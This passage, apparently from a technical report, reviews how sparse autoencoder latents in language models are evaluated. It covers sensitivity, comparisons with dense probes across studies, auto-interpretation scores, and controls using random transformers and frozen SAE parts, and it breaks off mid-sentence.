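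As in SynthSAEBench, latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and low precision and high recall when it was high. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but no SAE latent matched the dense probes.

Changing L0 changes what the latents represent, unlike moving a threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses synthetic data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features, but when it was 18, many latents were still correct. If a latent's direction mixes features, moving its threshold afterwards can't separate them.

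Zhang and Wang describe sharding, another way for one feature to end up in several latents. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, one latent fires in contexts with "the" and another in contexts with possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its output in similar ways. But the latents fired together only seven times, while one fired 316 times in total and the other 57. Each would have low recall for whatever the shared direction represents, even though neither is a more specific version of the other.

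### Sensitivity

Measuring recall requires a label, and recall may be low because the label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by using the latent's own examples to define what it should detect. They collect 15 texts on which a latent fires, ask a language model to write ten similar ones without giving it any description of the latent, and define the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

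In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 latents had an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A latent can therefore have a clear description and still fail to activate on at least half of the texts that fit it, although only about 6% of these latents did.

Human raters judged whether 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent resembled the original examples, without knowing which texts these were. They found 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. This supports the method, at least for latents with clear descriptions, which were the only kind the raters saw.

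The figures may make SAEs look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that needed more context than a short snippet. This left only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled from this SAE. Average sensitivity also fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. They saw the same trend in smaller SAEs of seven types, on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

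Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, use paraphrases instead. If $A_i(x)$ is 1 when latent $i$ fires on text $x$ and 0 otherwise, its sensitivity is

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big]$$

Sensitivity is how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase $x'$ of it. The experiment used TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with three widths and three values of $k$, the number of latents that may be active. For rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, mean sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.591 at $k=64$ and 0.497 at $k=128$. Width made almost no difference, and reconstruction improved as $k$ rose.

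A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold. A latent is active only if its value is positive and among the k largest, so it can switch off because the values of other latents rose. One rare latent ranked 128th when at most 128 could be active, and after a paraphrase it fell to 155th and switched off. Across all active latents, 94% of those closest to the cut-off dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

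Huang and colleagues used this finding to design a training penalty that keeps a latent ranked above its nearest competitors on paraphrases. On new texts, it raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 small from 0.467 to 0.555. The gain was much smaller in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and there was none in Gemma-2-9B, which is too large to count as a small model. The starting values also differ widely between models, so a figure from GPT-2 small is a poor guide to the sensitivity of a latent in Qwen.

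The two studies seem to disagree. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and higher sensitivity when more latents were active, whereas Huang and colleagues found that width had no clear effect and that raising $k$ harmed rare latents. Several differences in design could explain this. Tian and colleagues averaged over fairly common latents, mostly in SAEs with much larger dictionaries, and tested individual tokens. Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity on activations averaged over a whole text, even though the SAE had learned to reconstruct single tokens. The set of "rare" latents also changes with each SAE, so Huang and colleagues did not follow the same latents as $k$ rose. The effect of L0 on sensitivity remains unsettled outside these setups.

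Sensitivity has two limits as evidence for a latent's name. A latent that responds to the word "purchase" should switch off when a paraphrase uses "buy", so a low score is evidence against a claim that the latent tracks meaning, but not against a claim that it tracks wording. A latent that is always on has a sensitivity of 1, so sensitivity, like recall, should be reported with a measure that counts false positives.

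### Matching the metric to the claim

| Claim about the latent | Class balance and examples | Metric | Score without information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its firings usually mark the concept | Natural positive rate, with many negatives | Precision at a stated threshold | The positive rate $p$ |
| It fires on most texts with the concept | Varied positives; the balance doesn't matter | Recall, reported with the false positive rate | 1 if always on |
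| It keeps firing when the wording changes | New texts or paraphrases based on its own examples | Sensitivity, reported with precision | 1 if always on |
| It separates the concept from a named alternative | Equal classes, with that alternative as the negatives | Balanced accuracy or ROC AUC | 0.5 |
| Its strongest activations mark the concept | Natural positive rate | Average precision | About $p$ |
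| Its name is neither too broad nor too narrow | Natural positive rate, with many negatives | F1 or Matthews correlation | Up to $2p/(1+p)$ for F1; 0 for Matthews |
| More specific latents have not taken over its cases | Positives that a dense probe classifies correctly | Recall and absorption rate | Recall of 1 and no absorption if always on |

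## Whether SAE latents beat simpler classifiers

A latent can score well on a suitable metric and still do no better than a much simpler classifier on the same texts. The choice of classifier strongly affects the comparison and may partly explain why two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about SAEs.

### Four comparison classifiers

A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a text, and nothing from the language model. It often applies TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that few texts contain. A single-neuron probe uses one of the model's neurons in place of a latent. A dense probe has a weight for every entry of the activation vector, usually the vector at the text's last token. A pooled dense probe first combines the activations from all the tokens.

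| Classifier | What it uses | What it would show by matching the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Word counts | Vocabulary is enough for the task, so the SAE's score is weak evidence of a feature for meaning |
| Single neuron | One unit of the model | The SAE has not isolated the concept better than the model's own units do |
| Dense probe | One activation vector | The SAE adds nothing to predictions from that vector |
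| Pooled dense probe | The activations at every token | Any lead over a last-token probe may come from using more of the text, not from the latents |

Dense probes are hard to beat because an SAE's encoder is almost linear. Where a ReLU latent is active, it ranks texts in the same order as its detecting vector $e_i$, and a dense probe can use that direction too. With plenty of clean data, a single latent therefore has little advantage over a dense probe. Any advantage should appear when data are scarce or noisy, because choosing a few latents from a list leaves less room for error than fitting thousands of weights, as long as some of the latents fit the concept.

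### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, with public SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents on layer 20, and checked the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are much larger than the small models this report covers. The 113 yes-or-no tasks include judging whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", whether one sentence implies another, and which emotion a tweet expresses.

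The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents at the last token, chosen by difference in means. The five baseline methods used the raw activations at the same token:

- logistic regression, which is the ordinary dense probe
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components, the few directions along which they vary most
- nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples
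- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Picking the best SAE probe by its test score would reward luck, so the researchers imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data:

1. Fit each baseline with ten different settings and keep the setting with the highest AUC on validation data, which are separate from the test data.
2. Choose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
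3. Add the SAE probes to the list of candidates and choose again.
4. Subtract the test AUC in step 2 from the new one.

If $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of SAE probes, and "best" means best on the validation data, the result for one dataset is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B \cup S\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B\big)$$

The difference is zero whenever the procedure still picks a baseline, and it can be negative. Suppose an SAE probe has an AUC of 0.91 on validation data and 0.87 on test data, while the best baseline has 0.90 and 0.89. The procedure picks the SAE probe, and the test AUC falls by 0.02.

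| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing: up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive, in training and test data | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
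| Covariate shift | Changed test texts on eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

The selection procedure does not work for the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so for these the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

In the harder conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. This is weaker support for them than it seems, because with very few training examples several methods reached a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE.

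Including several SAE probes hurts SAEs, because any of those probes could win the validation round by luck. But the researchers used test scores to choose which SAEs to include, which helps SAEs slightly. Neither choice seems to decide the outcome, since SAE probes also had a lower average AUC when compared directly, without the selection step. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets but brought no average gain in the first four conditions. The researchers did not repeat the covariate shift test on that model.

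The covariate shift results show how a probe built on well-named latents can fail. For the "living room" task, the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The best single latent, which fires on mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on the original test set and 0.64 on the French one. It responds to the English phrase much more than to any of 15 translations, and not at all to the French. The researchers also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, then dropped those that seemed spurious. This raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on a third. Spurious latents therefore explain only a small part of the drop, and the larger problem was that relevant latents responded to a narrower range of text than their names suggest.

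### Probes that use the whole text

The 2024 Anthropic study of classifiers reported a slight advantage for SAEs. It took the maximum of each latent over the prompt and, for the baseline, the maximum of each entry of the activation vector. This comparison is unequal because a latent's maximum measures how strongly the latent fired anywhere in the prompt, whereas a single entry of an activation vector usually has no particular meaning.

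Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to use. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the probe's score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{\,x_s \cdot q}}$$

Training sets the vector $v$, which measures the concept, and the vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets. The probe can concentrate its weight on one informative word or spread it over the whole text.

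On a random sample of the datasets, SAE probes at the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over the text raised this to 19.6% while the baseline still used only the last token. When validation scores determined whether each method used its last-token or pooled version, the figure fell to 8.7%. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so a handful of tasks accounts for the whole change. The paper, however, describes a sample of 60 datasets. Pooling does not always help the dense probe. It raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.903 on questions about everyday physics but lowered it from 0.981 to 0.954 on recognising politicians.

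### A study in which summed latents did better

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model. Their tasks included detecting toxic text, unsafe instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and sorting requests by intent.

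They added up each latent's activations over all tokens and then replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1, and with 0 otherwise:

$$F_i = \sum_t z_{i,t}, \qquad F_i^{\text{bin}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_i > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A logistic regression then used all the latents, 16,000 or more, instead of a selected few. Its input resembles a bag of words, since it records which latents fired appreciably in a text but not where. On most tasks, this classifier had a higher F1 than either a TF-IDF bag of words or a dense probe on the last token. The lead over the bag of words is more interesting because both methods use the whole text. It suggests that the latents add something to word counts on these tasks, though it doesn't show that any one latent is named correctly.

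Latents did not consistently beat dense probes. Gallifant and colleagues report toxicity classification scores in several languages for the two 9B models at three layers, with the test texts either in the original language or translated into English. Latents scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, dense probes scored higher in four, and they tied in one. The average difference was less than 0.001. But in an experiment that varied the amount of training data, they report an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90 for latents and 0.80 to 0.85 for dense probes. When they compared methods across languages, the full set of latents reached the highest peak scores, but a few latents chosen by difference in means had a higher average.

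### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement may come partly from which tokens each classifier could use. Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE classifier the whole text and the dense probe only the last token. In the other study, the same mismatch raised the SAE's win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, and a pooled dense probe removed more than half of that gain. A pooled dense probe might also have reduced the lead that Gallifant and colleagues found, but they did not test one.

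The studies also differ in the number of latents, the tasks and the metric. Gallifant and colleagues point to feature selection as a possible cause, since using every latent may preserve information that is lost when only 16 or 128 are kept. Binarisation alone is a less likely explanation, because performance got worse when Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold of 1 to their pooled latents. But this was not an exact replication, since they had pooled by taking maximums instead of sums and kept only 128 latents.

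In their 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the two studies and warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling or baselines. Both studies tested pooled latents. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is evidence that the baseline mattered in one set of experiments, but we can't infer from it how much the baseline mattered in another set with different data, selection rules and classifiers. Finding out would require keeping the model, layer, data split, labels and amount of tuning fixed while changing the other factors one at a time. Until then, the fairest reading is that summed latents can make a good classifier but haven't been shown to beat an equally well-designed dense probe.

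### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task where they expected SAEs to do well. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks. They expected a dense probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a probe on a few SAE latents to depend only on the main concepts.

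The 3,850 test prompts included difficult positives and negatives. Some hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, while others asked for an innocuous edit to a harmful text, such as converting it to capitals. A classifier therefore couldn't identify the positives from the word "harmful" or a violent topic alone.

Dense probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse, although it came close in some cases after the team trained the SAE further on chat data. Contrary to the team's prediction, probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in the training set but did less well on the new ones. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations were also slightly worse than those trained on the originals, so part of the gap comes from reconstruction error.

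The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they cleaned the data. This also helped the dense probe, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's contribution. However, an SAE may not be necessary for finding such flaws. In a dataset of human and machine-written text, a latent for punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same cue by running an ordinary dense probe over other text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores.

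Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and moved to other research for the time being. They based this on several failed applications and known faults such as absorption, and said the probing results alone would not have been enough. They also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on new data.

### Whether a worse classifier means a false name

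These results are evidence about how useful SAEs are for classification, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular latent is labelled correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues' main comparisons use 16 or 128 latents at once, and some individual latents can do well even when the average over 113 datasets is poor. In the same study, a latent described as responding to basketball had an AUC of 0.94 for identifying basketball players from athletes' names.

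A correctly named latent can still lose to a dense probe, because only the probe is trained on the labels. Suppose a latent exactly matches one of the model's features, and that feature agrees with the human labels on 95% of texts. A classifier using only that latent can reach 95% accuracy, while a dense probe might reach 98% by combining the same direction with others to fit the labels. One commenter on the DeepMind update suggested this could happen with harmful intent, because the model's concept may differ slightly from the one the benchmark's designers had in mind.

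A test that nearly every latent fails rarely helps separate correct names from wrong ones, as the ratio of pass rates from the start of this report shows. Suppose 97% of correctly named latents and 99% of wrongly named ones score below a dense probe (invented figures). If we start with 50% belief in a name, a loss to the probe lowers it to 49.5%. A win would raise it to 75%, but few latents win.

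The en passant latent described earlier scores slightly below the linear probe but far above the random-weights baseline. Its large lead over that baseline supports the latent's name much more than the small gap to the probe counts against it.

A latent sometimes scores poorly because the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text but has an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences where the latent and the labels differed looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as correct. A majority vote of three large language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which is partly to be expected because a classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors.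 On all the sentences together, the latent and the trained probes were about equally accurate, so the result doesn't show that the latent is the better detector overall. It does show that a modest score against human labels can understate how well a latent detects what it is named for.

A high score also doesn't confirm that a latent represents the concept it is named after. In the same study, a single latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three AG News topics. It can't represent three different topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute its high scores to the length of the texts.

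A dense probe is still useful for testing a latent's name if it serves as a ceiling. When a latent has an AUC of 0.55 and a dense probe reaches 0.99, the information is present in the activations and the latent captures almost none of it. This is strong evidence against the claim that the latent detects the concept. When both score 0.55, the model may not represent the concept at that token, at least not linearly. The latent's own score and the size of the gap matter more for the name than which classifier scores higher.

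Researchers disagree about how well practical usefulness can substitute for a direct test of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so reconstruction error and similar measures can improve without any gain in understanding. They say that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve results on some practical task that is hard to fake. The DeepMind team reasoned similarly and chose a task that people with no interest in interpretability would consider worthwhile. On this view, beating a strong baseline is the best, and perhaps the only, available substitute for knowing a model's true concepts.

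Marks, who led the SHIFT experiment, objected in a discussion of the DeepMind update. He expects that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not give probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He thinks DeepMind's experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim specific to SAEs. He adds that a dense probe needs labelled data that isolate the concept, whereas SHIFT removed gender from a classifier without such data. He accepts that this example is less impressive than it first seemed, because simply deleting gendered words also worked.

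A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. That inference is reasonable when testing whether the SAE has a latent for harmful intent, but the gap is weaker evidence about its other latents. The update also raises the possibility that the model has no single feature for harmful intent. In that case, a dense probe could succeed by mixing many features, and the SAE would have missed nothing.

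When a model's true features are unknown, researchers can do more than measure whether its latents are useful. Hard negatives, paraphrases and interventions on the model can all show that a latent's name is false. These tests require researchers to choose the right alternatives, and a practical task with strong baselines offers some protection against tests that happen to suit the method. But Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy, and accept that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest repeating the work on models trained on board games, where the relevant properties are known.

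Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe if someone already has labels and only wants good predictions. They see a stronger case for an SAE when people want to discover concepts they had not thought to label, or to reuse the same latents for many questions.

### Models under 3 billion parameters

There is much less evidence for small models, and most of it concerns narrow tasks. Single latents did worse than linear probes in the board-game transformers and on the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), who found that SAE latents in GPT-2 small were worse than the model's own neurons at separating geographic facts. These results agree with the findings on larger models, but none covers a broad range of natural text.

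Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight types of SAE on all their datasets. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The experiment was meant to rank SAE designs, and they report no test on Gemma-2-2B of selection with and without SAE probes.

The favourable evidence on Gemma 2 2B has a different gap. Gallifant and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show how latents from the 2B model compare with dense probes on that same model, because its dense-probe baseline averages the best scores from all three models, two of which have 9 billion parameters. They also found that latents from the 2B model could predict whether the larger instruction-tuned model would answer a question correctly, nearly as well as that model's own latents could. This is a promising use of a small model, but it tests whether the latents are predictive together,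 not what any one of them represents.

Neither study tested a model near 100 million parameters, and the result at that size is hard to predict. Pythia-70M's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so a dense probe has far fewer weights to fit than in a 9-billion-parameter model, which should reduce the advantage of choosing a few latents when data are scarce. But a small model may represent complex concepts such as harmful intent poorly or not at all, in which case dense probes would lose accuracy too.

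## Whether random features score as well

A dense probe shows how high a latent's score could be. To estimate what the score would be without the learning that should explain it, researchers can use a random control, which replaces learned weights with random numbers. If the score hardly changes, it is weak evidence for any claim about what the model or the SAE has learned.

Scoring latents from a randomised system gives an estimate of how often false claims pass. As an invented example, suppose 60% of latents from a trained model have descriptions that score above 0.9, and so do 50% of latents from a random one. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so if the probability that a latent reflects something learned was 50% before scoring, a score above 0.9 raises it to only about 55%.

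Researchers can randomise the language model and train an ordinary SAE on it, which tests whether a score depends on what the model has learned from text. They can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE, which tests whether the score depends on what the SAE has learned. These controls can give different results. In the chess experiment described earlier, randomising the model cut coverage from 0.48 to 0.11, but that doesn't show what a partly random SAE would have scored on the trained model.

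### How auto-interpretation scores work

Much of the evidence concerns auto-interpretation scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. Korznikov and colleagues, who ran the experiment with 3,200 synthetic features, also scored latents from real models:

1. Pick 200 latents at random, leaving out any that almost never fire.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts on which a latent fires most strongly, and ask for a short description.
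3. Give the description to a separate GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 texts that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random texts that don't.
4. Ask which texts activate the latent, and record the accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5.

A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each text, and the scoring model predicts whether the latent fires on them.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that such scores mix the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent. Some latents that Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) published from Pythia-6.9B, which is larger than a small model, illustrate the problem:

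| What the published examples have in common | Generated description, shortened | Fuzzing score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| The company Procter & Gamble | Fragments of words, often function words or prefixes | 0.713 |
| Names beginning with "Kre", such as Kreiger | Words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or return | 0.961 |
| Names of actresses, mostly Angelina Jolie | Parts of surnames | 0.900 |
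| Postal addresses in Europe | Numbers used as identifiers in formal documents | 0.957 |

The company latent is easy to name but scores low because its description is poor. The other three score highly, although their descriptions look wrong or too broad from the few examples shown. Wrongly marked tokens are seldom part of a surname or a number, so even an overly broad description is enough to identify most of the correctly marked ones. Only hard negatives, such as the surnames of male politicians, would reveal the error.

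The auto-interpretation score can also stay nearly the same when the latents' effect on the model changes. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek, 2026) added a small penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. This roughly doubled how often latents successfully steered the model's output, but the average auto-interpretation score barely changed.

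### Randomly initialised language models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of each. They claimed in the paper's original title that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The results better support the current title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which is about the metrics instead.

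| Version of the model | Weights inside the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, but the same each time a token occurs |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | The model's own embeddings before training |
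| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every position |

Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, with 32 active on each token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe them and score the descriptions by fuzzing.

The trained model and its three random versions had similar scores at every model size, and their reconstruction measures were broadly similar. The noise control scored about as well as guessing. For example, five of its latents from early layers of Pythia-6.9B scored between 0.46 and 0.57. Training SAEs on a billion tokens gave the same pattern for the 70M and 410M models.

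Auto-interpretation scores did fall for some faulty SAEs. On Pythia-1B, SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored slightly worse in early layers and much worse in later ones. But SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active latents per token scored about the same as the standard ones, even though they were clearly worse at reconstructing activations.

### Why token identity survives random weights

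A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but its activations still have structure. If $e(w_t)$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$, and $u_t^{(l)}$ is what layer $l$ adds there, the residual stream after $L$ layers is

$$x_t = e(w_t) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_t^{(l)}$$

The first term, the token embedding, is the same every time "tasks" occurs. The later terms also depend partly on that embedding. Context enters only through attention, which in a random model mixes in other tokens regardless of their meaning. Occurrences of "tasks" therefore tend to have similar activations, and an SAE can learn a latent for them.

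The noise control supports this explanation. It keeps all the learned layers but gives a token a different vector each time it appears, and the scores fall to chance. Random layers are enough for a high score when each token's embedding is consistent.

Heap and colleagues argue more generally that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their inputs. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse amounts $z$, so an SAE can still look for them. In their toy experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer network also appeared almost equally sparse whether the inputs were sparse or Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore also create some of the structure that an SAE finds. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect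 contributes.

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter notes that latents for a single token are the easiest to describe. A list of nine latents from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B is consistent with this. Each fires on one word or fragment in its top examples, such as "small", "tasks" or "Stark". The "Stark" latent fires on Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions, which share a string of letters but no obvious meaning.

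The name "the token Stark" would be correct for that latent, even though the model is random. A high score is therefore evidence that a latent's description is accurate, but poor evidence that the model has learned to represent the concept, because a random model can produce the same score.

Inspecting the latents may reveal differences that don't show up in the average score. The thread quotes an experiment by Bricken and colleagues (2023), who trained an SAE on their one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many single-token latents, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code. They could not find convincing interpretations for the latter.

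### Token distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues propose a simple measure that separates latents for one token from latents that respond to many. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, let $q_v$ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on $v$ in its top examples. The token distribution entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \ln q_v$$

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0. A latent with 90% of its activation on "small" and 10% on "tiny" has an entropy of 0.33, and one that responds equally to 20 words has an entropy of 3.0. The paper reports entropy on a different scale, where the same five latents from the noise control have values between 0.56 and 0.61.

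Average entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models. It was lower in the random models and did not rise, which suggests that their latents remained close to token detectors in every layer. The noise control had high entropy in all layers, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful.

Entropy is more useful together with the auto-interpretation score. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, scores tended to fall as entropy rose. The trained model also had latents with high values on both, which respond to many different tokens in a way that a description can still predict. For example, the latent for actresses has an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900, whereas a latent for the word "black" has an entropy of only 0.096 and a score of 0.993.

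Entropy doesn't directly measure abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that fires equally on "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" has an entropy of 1.1 but detects a single word. A latent that fires on "Apple" only when it means the company has an entropy of 0, even though it must use context. Hard negatives that use the same word in another sense can distinguish this latent from one that only detects the token.

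### Latents that reappear in a second SAE

A later control measures reproducibility instead of using descriptions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. A latent counts as reappearing in another SAE if at least one of that SAE's directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

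About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When the researchers trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 instead, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Auto-interpretation scores could still be high on the random model, so they did not distinguish it from the trained model as reproducibility did.

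GPT-2's vocabulary may explain part of this. It has about 50,000 tokens, but each SAE had 16,384 latents, so the latents of SAEs on the random model may represent different tokens or mixtures of tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this.

A latent can reappear and still have the wrong name, and some latents may reflect something real even if they don't reappear. In a synthetic test, 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the plane, but the latents for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many pairs of directions can describe the same plane. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On the trained GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L0 similar to the TopK SAE's, although the ReLU SAE reconstructed activations less well.

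### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE. They built three kinds of frozen SAE, each with one part fixed at random values or held near them while the rest trained normally:

- The frozen decoder has random directions $d_i$ that never change. Training sets the encoder, which determines when each latent fires.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but they may move. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has fallen below 0.8 goes back to that limit.
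- The frozen encoder has random detecting vectors $e_i$ that never change. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end of training. At that point, most of its directions were still close to their starting values.

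The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probe accuracy | Five-latent probe accuracy | Causal editing |
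|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report baseline scores close to those of the trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These are the best baseline scores for each metric. The probing score comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, which also came close to the trained SAE on auto-interpretation. No single frozen SAE matched the trained SAE on every metric.

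The scores were nevertheless nearly tied for JumpReLU on the same layer, where an SAE with a frozen decoder reached 0.702 with a one-latent probe and the trained SAE reached 0.704. The gap was larger on layer 19, where the best frozen JumpReLU SAE reached 0.736 and the trained one 0.813. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a model well above the small range, the frozen SAE reached 0.768 and the trained one 0.798.

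### How much the frozen SAEs can still learn

Probing and auto-interpretation scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so it is a weak control for claims about detection. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control, and it scored lower. Its one-latent probe achieved about 62% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Only about 30% of its latents had an auto-interpretation score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE's average score was 0.90. Auto-interpretation can therefore separate trained latents from random ones if the researcher randomises the encoder.

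The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the spread of real activations, measured on 100,000 tokens. With uniformly random directions, explained variance was only 0.430, but the probe score fell just slightly, to 0.669.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. At the limit, a direction has the form

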